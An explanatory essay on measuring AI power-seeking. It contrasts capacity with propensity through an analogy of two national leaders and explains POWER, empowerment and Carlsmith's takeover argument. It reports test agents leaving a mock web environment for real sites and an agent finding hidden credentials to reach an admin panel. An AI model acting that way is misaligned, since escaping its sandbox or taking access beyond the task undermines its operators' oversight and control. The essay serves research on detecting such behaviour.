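# Propensity and capacity in measures of power: how a small state's aggressive leader can outrank a great power's restrained one

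## What it means to have power and to seek it

An agent seeks power when it chooses actions that expand what it can do later. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in power-seeking because a system that gathered enough resources and influence might escape human control. They have proposed several measures, some of which score only the position an agent occupies. Others score the agent's choices, or what happens when a given agent acts in a given position.

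Suppose the leader of a minor state with a small army and a modest treasury takes nearly every chance to expand. She presses old border claims and buys up a neighbour's debt. The leader of a major state has far more such chances but takes almost none of them.

The leader of the large country is far more powerful than the leader of the small one. If he gave up his restraint tomorrow, he could do more in a month than she could in a decade. But she seeks power more than he does, so an onlooker could reasonably fear both of them. It is harder to say who will gain more power over the next ten years, because that depends on how much she can actually get hold of and on whether his country grows while he sits still. She might double her power if her neighbours are weak, or lose all of it if they are strong. Even if she gains more than he does, she may well end the decade as the less powerful of the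 two.

### The terms

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes one might want. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a mathematical paper on agents that learn from reward, uses nearly the same definition. Money is a form of power because it helps with many goals, while a person under physical restraint has little of it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) compares the ranges open to agents as sets of achievable results, where a result may be a gamble with known odds. On his simplest test, position A confers more power than position B if an agent in A could achieve everything an agent in B could, and more. The leader of the major state passes this test only roughly, because a small country can sometimes host peace talks that nobody would trust a great power to host. Tarsney accepts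 that real choices rarely satisfy so strict a test, since most close off some possibilities while opening others. He also argues that no notion of power suited to predicting the behaviour of agents with unknown goals will rank every pair of options. Calling one leader more powerful therefore involves a judgement about which outcomes to count and how heavily. That judgement is easy for these two leaders but would be harder for two states of similar size and different strengths.

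Capacity is what an agent's position and resources would let it achieve, whether or not it tries. The restrained leader therefore loses no capacity by leaving it unused.

Propensity is how strongly an agent tends to choose the power-gaining options among those it has. Because it is relative to the available options, the leader of a tiny state can have as high a propensity as anyone. *SysAdmin* (2026) tests an AI model in the role of a computer administrator who should use no more access than the job requires. It treats propensity as an inclination that a system displays in a given setting, so a high reading in one setting may not carry over to another.

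A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. The environment consists of the situations the agent faces, the actions available to it, and their consequences, including how other agents respond. Propensity is a property of the policy, but judging it also requires knowing the environment, because the environment determines which actions gain power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes an experiment in which software agents played hide-and-seek and earned points only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place. Seizing a block gains power in that game because blocks can be used as barriers, but it would gain none in a game where blocks did nothing.

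A hybrid measure depends on both the policy and the environment. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses one for AI agents that play text-based games. The measure adds up physical energy, money, effects on well-being and social influence across sample playthroughs that the policy produces, so the total changes if either the policy or the game changes.

### States, actions and rewards

Much of the formal work models choice over time as a Markov decision process. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of that work, gives a readable account of the model. A warehouse robot can serve as an example.

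The robot has three states: Dock, Floor and Off. At Dock it can stay, drive to Floor, or switch off. On Floor it can stay or drive back to Dock. It cannot leave Off, so Off is a terminal state. The transitions are the rules for which state follows which action. Here each action has one certain result, but in general the transitions give a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action.

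The reward is a number attached to each state, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. Suppose that it is 1 on Floor and 0 elsewhere. The discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At a rate of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value and a reward two steps away for 0.81. (Confusingly, a high discount rate in this literature means patience.)

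A policy now amounts to one action for each state. Starting from Dock, "drive out and stay out" is worth

0 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

Shuttling between Dock and Floor collects a reward only on every other step and is worth about 4.7. Staying at Dock and switching off are both worth nothing. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, so for this reward the robot should leave Dock and not return.

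If the reward is moved so that Off gives a reward of 1 and the other states give 0, the best policy from Dock is to switch off at once, which is again worth 9. The robot's behaviour changes because its goal has changed, even though the warehouse is the same. Comparing the two goals also shows how the positions differ. A robot at Dock can do well under either reward, while a robot in Off does perfectly if the reward is for being off but can never collect any if it is for being on the floor.

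This is a simple example of capacity, and it explains why Turner and colleagues begin with an environment that has no reward. Their measure, POWER, is how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. The calculation leaves out an actual agent's habits, and includes its goals only to the extent that someone builds a guess about them into the average.

The basic model simplifies by having a single decision-maker, so the transitions have to include everyone else's behaviour. When a neighbour rearms, the expansionist leader therefore faces a different environment, even though her territory, army and policy have not changed.

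### Power held and power gained

Power held is the amount an agent has at a given moment, and power gained is the amount it adds over a period. The difference is roughly that between wealth and saving, and people confuse them in much the same way. The richest household on a street may not be the one that saved the most this year.

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another when it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This compares the available actions with each other, regardless of how much power the agent had before. By this definition, a general who retreats in good order when he could have surrendered is seeking power, even though he ends the day with less than he began it with. Conversely, if prospectors strike oil under the major state, its leader gains power without seeking it, because he gains it whichever option he takes.

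Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds two complications: power-seeking is a matter of degree, and it can vary between situations under the same policy. An agent may seek as much power as possible in one situation and as little as possible in another, so many pairs of policies have no overall ranking. A leader who seeks power aggressively abroad but shows restraint at home can be ranked against one who does the reverse only after someone decides how much weight to give foreign and domestic conduct.

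Another complication is that agents spend power. A policy may build up power to use it on a particular outcome, much as a consumer earns money to buy things. If the expansionist leader builds up power for nine years and stakes it all on a war in the tenth, her gain looks large at the end of year nine but may be negative a year later. Any score for power gained therefore needs a stated start and end time, because the choice of end time can reverse the result.

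### Power to achieve things and power over others

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws on older philosophical work to distinguish two senses of "power." Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Power-over is the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise would not.

Only power-over can by its nature require a loser, and it doesn't always. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it, and it would be odd to say that it disempowers them. Bales calls illegitimate power over someone "domination", which always has a victim. Power-to does not inherently require a victim. A researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich, and the patients can also do more than before.

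Turner and colleagues, like Tarsney, define power as power-to, so a high score on a measure built from their definitions does not by itself mean that anyone has lost anything. Our expansionist would gain a similar amount of power-to whether she doubled her harvest by draining a marsh or annexed the valley next door, but only the annexation would take something from her neighbours.

Bales uses the distinction to criticize the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's power comes at another's expense. Domination does come at another party's expense, but the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power are about power-to. To repair the argument, someone has to show how an AI system's power-to would lead to a loss for people. Bales suggests that a system might take scarce resources, such as land, or use what it has acquired to control people.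 Both are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

He also notes that power-over requires only the ability, so the restrained leader has power over his weaker neighbours even when he does nothing. More capacity does not necessarily mean a greater danger of people being controlled. A weak AI system would probably fail to gain control of people. An extremely strong one might have no use for their labour and face little threat from them, which would remove two reasons for controlling them, though it could still change the world in ways that left them worse off.

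### Why the case for catastrophe needs both

The best-known argument that connects power-seeking to catastrophe comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By power he means whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, which Bales reads as power-to. The argument has six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. By 2070:

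1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power in today's world (hacking, say, or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
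4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with large effects, which Carlsmith illustrates as more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. Some of this will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 he put the chance of the whole chain at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

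The third and fourth premises concern propensity. The first and fifth concern capacity, since the first requires advanced abilities and the fifth requires the attempt to gain power to succeed. Skill counts as a resource here, so a system may start with no money or office and still have great capacity because it is good at acquiring them.

Carlsmith illustrates a lack of propensity to seek power with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system does not break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers come to remove it. It can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it does nothing to stop people from correcting the fault. This reasoning probably does not apply to every case.

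The reasoning works for a system that starts out controlling a power grid, but it is weaker for one that already controls a nuclear arsenal, because that system could cause a catastrophe by mistake without seeking any power.

Propensity without enough capacity is also less alarming. Carlsmith imagines a brilliant hacker who writes poorly but tries to win influence through journalism instead of hacking. Later statements of the worry also include both propensity and capacity. Tarsney describes the dangerous agent as one that has superhuman capabilities and values power as a means. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists the claim that AI systems may be inclined to seek power separately from the claim that they could succeed.

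Thorstad thinks the weak point is propensity, particularly its degree. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The usefulness of power to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish a propensity that strong. Similarly, an expansionist leader who takes nearly every chance to seize territory may still refuse to massacre the people who live there.

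Carlsmith considers a related objection, that many humans do not seem especially hungry for power. He answers that power-seeking depends on how an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is great and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Picking up the cheque robs nobody, so scruples may still limit what an agent will do for power, but the example suggests that within those limits it will do more as power becomes easier to get. If the major state's leader has held back only because expansion was difficult, his record is weak evidence of what he would do once it became easy.

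## Measuring what a position lets an agent do

Two well-known measures score only an agent's capacity. POWER measures how well the agent could do at many possible goals, while empowerment measures how much the agent's actions could change what happens next, without reference to goals. Both depend heavily on how one defines what the agent could do.

### How POWER works

Turner and colleagues start from the value of the best policy, which was 9 for the warehouse robot at Dock under either of its two rewards. An observer who doesn't know which reward an agent has can draw rewards at random from some distribution, work out the best achievable value for each, and take the average. The agent knows its goal and picks the best policy for it, so the averaging reflects only the observer's ignorance.

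This average already ranks Dock above Off, but it has two defects. First, it includes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. A robot that starts at Dock and is rewarded for being there collects 1 before it has done anything. POWER subtracts that first reward.

The other defect is that the average grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. With a discount rate of γ, the weights on all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Without the first step they add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum gives an average reward per step, in which near steps weigh more than distant ones. The definition is therefore

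POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where s is the state, R is the reward, V* is the value of the best policy for that reward, and E is the average over the distribution of rewards.

Suppose each of the robot's three states has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. The robot cannot leave Off, so Off's POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From Dock, the robot can reach any of the three states in one step and remain there, so Dock's POWER is the average of the best of three draws, 3/4. Floor has slightly less POWER than Dock because the robot must pass through Dock to reach Off. Floor's POWER is about 0.74 at γ = 0.9 and 0.70 at γ = 0.5, since a lower γ gives less weight to rewards delayed by the detour.

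No state can score above the average of the best reward in the whole environment, and Dock reaches that ceiling. But the ceiling is 3/4 only in a warehouse with three states. In a world with a hundred possible outcomes, an agent with a score of 3/4 would be unable to reach nearly all of them. Two leaders' scores are comparable only if both are computed from the same list of outcomes and the same distribution of goals.

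Turner and colleagues also prove that reversible moves change POWER very little for a patient agent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move between two states in one certain step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A patient leader whose army can march to the border today and home tomorrow has almost the same POWER whether the army is at the border or at home.

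Defining power by optimal value makes it hard to measure power gained. After a short talk that Turner gave in June 2020 under his online name, TurnTrout, Rob Miles asked whether an agent locked in a box already has the power that lies outside if it has thought of a good plan for getting out. Turner called this the big issue with that definition. An agent with consistent beliefs does not expect to gain power by carrying out a plan it already has, and its estimate of its own power changes when something surprises it. If the expansionist leader can certainly annex a valley next month, a patient version of POWER already counts most of the valley as hers. The annexation then adds little to her score, although her neighbours would say that she had gained a great deal.

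### How the score grows with the number of outcomes

The robot at Dock is one case of a simple rule. Suppose an agent can reach any of n final outcomes and stay in the one it prefers. If the agent is very patient, we can reasonably ignore the rewards along the way. If the outcomes' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is the average of the largest of n draws. The chance that all n draws fall below some number x is xⁿ, so the average maximum is n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 2/3 with two outcomes, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine.

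Being able to visit an outcome is worth less to an agent than being able to stay there. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can remain in one state for good but can occupy a second only every other step. The agent's POWER approaches 7/12 as it becomes more patient, about halfway between the scores for one outcome and for two.

A second outcome adds 0.17 to the score, but a tenth adds only 0.009. An agent with ninety-nine outcomes scores 0.99, while an agent with nine scores 0.90. This flattening makes sense for measuring how satisfied a randomly chosen goal would be, because someone with nine good options can usually find one nearly as good as the best of ninety-nine. It is less suitable when the concern is the one goal in a hundred that only the larger agent can reach. An average over goals can hide what makes a great power frightening, such as its ability to conquer a continent,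 because that is only one outcome among many.

The flattening also depends on the distribution of goals. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise worth nothing, so that an agent cares about only a few outcomes. POWER is then the chance that at least one reachable outcome is worth something, which is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.19 for two outcomes and 0.61 for nine. The agent with nine outcomes scored about a third more than the agent with two under uniform goals, but scores more than three times as much here, although neither position has changed.

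### Which goals to average over

Some distributions reverse the ranking. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, Off has the highest possible POWER. Oliver Habryka argued after the talk that averaging requires choosing how much each goal counts, and that a sufficiently strange choice makes the familiar notion of power disappear. TurnTrout answered that in an environment with finitely many states, one can treat the states alike and recover the ordinary notion. He conceded that the neutral choice is much less clear when there are infinitely many goals.

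The paper by Turner and colleagues has a more careful answer. It compares the POWER of two positions under every version of a goal distribution that can be made by shuffling which states get which rewards. If one position offers a copy of the other's options, and perhaps some more, it has more POWER in at least as many of these versions as the other does. This holds for any starting distribution.

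If the robot with γ = 0.9 has the goal of being off, Off scores 1 and Floor scores 0.9, because a robot on Floor arrives one step late. If the reward moves to Dock or Floor instead, Floor scores 1 and Off scores 0. Floor therefore scores higher in two of the three cases. This result is valid, but it weights every placement of the reward equally, and actual goals may be far from evenly spread. AI designers try to give their systems good goals, and leaders' goals come from their country's history and electorate.

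The list of states matters as much as the weights. If every state has an independent reward, an analyst can raise an agent's POWER by describing its situation in finer detail. A leader who can choose between peace and war scores 2/3. If the analyst splits peace into eight varieties that differ only in the wording of the treaty, the same leader has nine outcomes and scores 9/10. The score rises because the calculation lets the rewards for two treaty wordings differ as much as the rewards for peace and war. Analysts therefore have to decide which differences are worth counting before they compare two countries.

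### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure that doesn't depend on goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle at hand, because it keeps an option open. Empowerment measures such options by treating the agent's actions as a message to its own future and calculating how much information that message could carry.

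A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a switch reliably turns a lamp on or off, someone who sees the lamp afterwards can tell which of two actions the agent took, so the switch gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. If the switch fails one time in ten, doing the opposite of what the agent intends, the figure falls to 0.53 bits. If it fails half the time, the figure is zero, because the lamp still goes on and off but the agent has no influence over it.

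Formally, empowerment in a state s is

max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the action, S′ is the later state and p(a) is the mix of actions. I is the mutual information: how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum means that the calculation uses whichever mix of actions would carry the most information. The agent's real habits play no part. As Salge and colleagues put it, the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, and the agent need not do any of it.

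When every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues used a maze in which an agent can move north, south, east or west or stay put. In the open, it can reach five squares in one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, for 1.58 bits, and at the end of a corridor two, for 1 bit. After two steps in the open, there are 25 sequences of moves but only 13 squares to end in, so the agent has log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

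| Outcomes within reach | POWER, uniform goals | POWER, one outcome in ten matters | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 6.63 |

Empowerment also grows slowly but has no fixed ceiling, since doubling the number of reachable states always adds one bit. Salge and colleagues see its generality as an advantage, because the same formula could apply to money in a bank, social status among chimpanzees or sugar around a bacterium. Their version requires the agent to perceive the result of its actions. If a leader's orders transformed a distant province but no news ever came back, the change would add nothing to the leader's empowerment.

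Turner and colleagues make two objections to empowerment. The analyst must pick a number of steps, and in some environments the result rises and falls forever depending on whether that number is odd or even. Counting only the final states also misses choices along the way. For example, one traveller can take either of two trains, each of which stops overnight in its own town and ends in its own city. A second traveller can pick either town for the night and then either city. Each traveller could be in either of two towns after one step and either of two cities after two, so each has 1 bit of empowerment at both points. Yet the second can choose a pleasant town and a pleasant city independently, and will usually have more POWER. Counting whole journeys fixes this case by giving the first traveller 1 bit and the second 2, and Turner and colleagues accept that a repair along these lines might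 work.

The measure also doesn't account for what the options are for, which is harder to fix. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case with a person, a robot, four possible goals and a board of seven switches. The robot can let the switches respond to the person while blocking every route to the goals. The person then has eight distinguishable options at each of three steps, so the score is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, but none of the four goals is attainable. If the robot instead freezes the switches and opens the routes, the person can head for any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never go. That makes 13 possible histories and a score of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, less than half the first score, even though every goal is now attainable.

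One could leave the switches out of the count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a version of empowerment in which a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control. A sensor that excluded the switches would solve the switchboard problem, but someone has to decide what the sensor includes. That is close to deciding which goals matter, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

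The switchboard example is contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, which rules out worthless switches. They ranked the states by empowerment and by Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment score. Agreement between the two rankings averaged 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two measures evidently overlap, but an analyst could not safely substitute one for the other.

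### Empowerment of language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states or try every mix of actions for a real AI agent that browses the web. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) use records of what such agents did to estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment. This is the information that the agent's own actions carry about later states, averaged over the situations the agent encounters.

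The EELMA method first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get nearly the same numbers. It then trains neural networks to distinguish the observation that actually followed from observations taken from other runs. One score uses only the current observation, and a second also uses the action. If knowing the action makes the real future much easier to pick out, the action carried a lot of information about it. The average difference between the two scores estimates this information in bits.

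Song and colleagues checked this on text versions of two small puzzles where they could calculate the right answer directly. One was a five-by-five grid with boxes in the way, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks of different sizes between three rods. EELMA's ranking of states closely matched the direct ranking, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the observations at random, direct counting on the grid was typically off by 0.30 bits, and EELMA by 0.05 bits.

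Removing the agents' instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered their effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving them more memory of earlier steps raised it. Their rewards moved in the same direction as their effective empowerment.

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of mock websites where agents carry out tasks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all well behind today's best models. On three of the four sites, the models with higher effective empowerment also earned higher rewards (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). The shopping site showed no such relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. Across all sixteen pairs of model and site, the correlation was a modest 0.39, although simpler measures of variety in an agent's behaviour did worse.

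In some tests, high empowerment scores did not go with success at the task. On the mock version of Reddit, Qwen scored well on empowerment but poorly on its tasks. In 40% of its runs it had left the test environment for real websites, which offered many new states but didn't help it complete the task. In the retail half of a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones because they made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. The models passed only 3–7% of the retail tasks. In the airline half, where more attempts succeeded, the larger models had higher empowerment scores.

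Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect agents gaining access to more than they should. They hid a username and password on a shop's website and required the agent to find and enter them before it could reach the administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory did so in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, against −0.09 for invalid ones. (Average mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score is a result of the approximation.) The result is promising because the method did not need a list of suspicious actions, but the test covered only one kind of access on one site.

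Effective empowerment depends on an agent's behavior as well as its position. Classical empowerment assumes the best possible mix of actions, while EELMA uses the mix the agent actually chose, so two agents in the same position can get different scores. Song and colleagues computed both measures for the small puzzles, and the agents fell further below the maximum in puzzles with more boxes or disks.

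The new score doesn't measure propensity either. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation has an effective empowerment of zero there, however much the action changes the world, because an observer learns nothing new from hearing what it did. The agents in these experiments varied their actions partly because they had varied goals. A leader who annexed territory at every opportunity and one who never did could both score zero. The classical version is the one to use for comparing our two leaders' capacity, but neither version measures which leader is more aggressive.

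### The man facing a dozen soldiers

POWER and classical empowerment both assume that an agent can use any action open to it. TurnTrout objected to his own measure on this ground in the same 2020 talk. Suppose a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. You are probably still quite powerful as measured by average optimal value. Human brains are not secure systems, he said, so there may be a strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone looking at you. An optimal agent in your body would start with those twitches and then pursue its goal, whatever that was.

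Readers argued about whether such twitches exist, and one pointed to epilepsy, which shows that just seeing something can sometimes disable a brain. But the objection would hold even if such twitches were impossible, because simpler cases have the same form. Turner and colleagues note in their paper that some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it still seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

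They illustrate the point with an agent that has an astronomical number of actions. Half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent exploring by trial and error will soon find both outcomes on the left and the fifth outcome on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

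With uniform goals and a very patient agent, an agent that can use n outcomes has a POWER score of n/(n + 1). An optimal agent scores 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, so the right is the more powerful position for it. The ordinary agent can use two outcomes on the left and only one on the right, so it scores 2/3 and 1/2, and the left is the more powerful position for it.

The proposed repair replaces the optimal policy with the best one a realistic agent could find. Turner and colleagues write this as a function called pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy. POWER relative to pol is the average reward that those policies achieve. At the start of the example, an agent that knows nothing acts at random whatever its goal, and scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes and 5/6 if it learns about all five, so it gains power by learning, without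 moving. Under the repaired measure, the man facing the soldiers has very little power, because nothing he could think of would save him.

The drawback of this repair is that a position no longer has a score of its own. The measure was supposed to describe the situation, but it now also depends on the occupant's skill, and someone has to specify how much skill to assume. After the talk, Ben Pace asked how to tell which solutions a human can find. TurnTrout suggested limiting the algorithm's experience or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answers. Any such limit will be partly arbitrary, and a small change to it can change the score a great deal if a decisive plan lies just beyond the cut-off.

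Daniel Filan, another participant, also objected that the repair treats an agent as something that accepts a goal and produces a plan, while a trained game-playing system may have no place to insert a new goal. Turner agreed, but defended the picture as a conceptual tool for now.

This drawback seems acceptable here because the measure still excludes propensity. The function pol takes a hypothetical goal and returns what the agent could do about it. Scoring the restrained leader means asking how well he and his government would do if they wanted to conquer a neighbour, and also if they wanted to cure malaria or to be left alone. He wants only the last of these, but that doesn't affect his score. Capacity in this sense includes his skill as well as his territory and army, which matches how people ordinarily talk about a capable government.

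### When other agents act too

For a leader, the most important part of the environment is usually other people. Stavrianos extends the measure to this case in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, work that Turner supervised. The paper uses the example of a team project. With the same skills and role, you can achieve almost any aim you might have for the project if your teammates do whatever you want, but very little if they sabotage you.

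Stavrianos's definition holds the other players' strategies fixed. For each goal a player might have, it takes the expected reward of the best action against those strategies, then averages these rewards over the goals. The player's own strategy doesn't affect the result because the calculation always uses the best action, so POWER in a game still measures capacity. Turner rejected his initial idea of assuming that everyone else would try to thwart the player, whatever the player wanted. Most neighbours have aims that conflict only partly with one's own.

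The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The players' POWER usually adds up to more than that total, though Turner had expected the two to be equal. They are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making the best response to the others.

Suppose an attacker will strike one of two forts and a defender can guard only one. The attacker wins 1 if she strikes the unguarded fort, and otherwise the defender wins 1. Each has a single goal, so POWER doesn't need to be averaged over goals. Say the defender guards the northern fort 70% of the time while the attacker picks at random. The attacker could win 70% of the time by always striking south, so her POWER is 0.7. The defender can't do better than 0.5 against random attacks, so his POWER is 0.5. Their POWER adds up to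 1.2, though there is only 1 to be won, and the extra 0.2 is an opportunity the attacker isn't using. If the defender improves his play by guarding each fort half the time, the attacker's POWER falls to 0.5 and the sum falls to 1, while his own POWER stays the same.

Stavrianos takes this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents become more competent, because they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit. The theorem covers only complete conflict, and the wider claim is a conjecture. One commenter found the result rather obvious, and also pointed out that calculating anyone's POWER now requires knowing what everybody else will do. Assuming an equilibrium settles what they will do, but real governments are often far from equilibrium.

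Holding the others fixed also leaves out the power to change what they do, which leaders often use. Turner gives the example of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. The definition misses this because it counts only a player's best reply to what the others are already doing. It would also miss a threat that made a neighbour back down. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates similarly leave out indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide.

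Even with these limits, the multi-agent version captures how the minor state's leader gains capacity when her neighbours are careless or unwilling to fight. The great power is one of those neighbours, so its leader's restraint contributes to the power of the minor state's leader.

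## Measuring how strongly an agent tends to seek power

POWER and classical empowerment do not reflect the great-power leader's restraint, because both assume that he would use his position as well as possible. To measure propensity, researchers have to look at choices. They can rank the options in a situation by how much power each leads to and check which one the agent takes. They can also work out which options would be best for most goals, and use this to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. A third method is to put an agent in a test environment and count how often it takes more power than its task requires.

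### Ranking choices by the power they lead to

In the definition of power-seeking by Turner and colleagues, an action a seeks at least as much POWER as another action b in the same state when

E[POWER(next state after a)] ≥ E[POWER(next state after b)],

where E averages over the states to which each action might lead. For the warehouse robot at Dock, with a discount rate of 0.9 and uniform random rewards, staying leads to a POWER of 0.75, driving out to 0.74 and switching off to 0.50. On Floor, driving back to Dock leads to 0.75 and staying to 0.74.

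Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends this ranking from actions to policies. One policy seeks at least as much POWER as another if its action ranks at least as high in every state. Suppose robot A switches off at Dock but would drive from Floor to Dock, while robot B stays wherever it is. B's choice ranks higher at Dock and A's ranks higher at Floor, so neither policy ranks above the other.

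The robot has only six possible policies, and in three of the fifteen pairs, neither policy ranks higher in every situation where the two differ. This is far more common in larger environments, and two real leaders would differ in thousands of situations. If two policies differ in just ten situations, and each is equally likely to rank higher in any of them, the chance that one ranks higher in all ten is 1 in 512.

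The comparison also includes situations that never arise. Robot A's behaviour on Floor counts, even though a robot that starts at Dock and switches itself off will never get there. This makes sense because a tendency includes what an agent would do if circumstances changed, but an observer who only watches the robot will not see that behaviour.

Every environment has at least one maximally power-seeking policy, which takes the highest-ranked action in each state. For the robot, this policy is to return to Dock from Floor and then sit still, which is not the behavior people worry about in power-seeking machines.

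The thesis proves that if a perfectly patient agent can stay where it is, staying is always a maximally power-seeking action, because its POWER already counts everything it could reach later. The definition is much better at identifying agents that give up options than agents that use them.

The ranking can reverse with less patience. Suppose the expansionist leader can either seize a port, which would let her immediately choose one of four lasting outcomes, or start a railway, which would give her no choices for one year and then a choice of nine lasting outcomes. With uniform random rewards, the port gives her a POWER of 0.8 at any discount rate γ. The railway gives her 0.5 + 0.4γ, so it is the more power-seeking choice only if γ is above 0.75. An observer who sees her start the railway has to decide how far ahead to look before judging whether she sought power or passed it up.

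A larger problem is that the two leaders hold different offices, while Turner's ordering requires both policies to choose among the same actions in the same states. Suppose her options lead to POWER between 0.50 and 0.60, and she picks one that leads to 0.59. His options run from 0.80 to 0.95, and he picks one that leads to 0.81. If we ignored the restriction and compared 0.59 with 0.81, he would rank as the greater power-seeker, but so would anyone else in his office, because the lowest POWER available there (0.80) is higher than the most she could reach (0.60).

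We could instead measure how far each leader goes up their own range. She goes 90% of the way and he goes about 7%, which fits the ordinary judgement that she is more aggressive. But this score is an addition to Turner's definition. It can also mislead, because a leader whose best and worst options were almost identical could score anywhere from 0 to 100% on choices that hardly mattered.

### Inferring the tendency from the environment

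Even when nobody knows an agent's goals, its environment may help us predict what it will do. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, uses an imaginary agent called Sia to examine a view held by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, known as the instrumental convergence thesis. On this view, even if we know nothing about what Sia ultimately wants, we should expect her to want to survive, keep her present desires, improve herself and acquire resources, because these would help her with almost any aim. Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of part of the thesis.

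A very patient agent is at a fork in the road. The left road leads to one place, the right road branches to two, and the agent will stay for good wherever it ends up. The three places carry rewards of 5, 2 and 1, in any of six possible orders. The agent should go left in the two orders that put the 5 on the left, and right in the other four.

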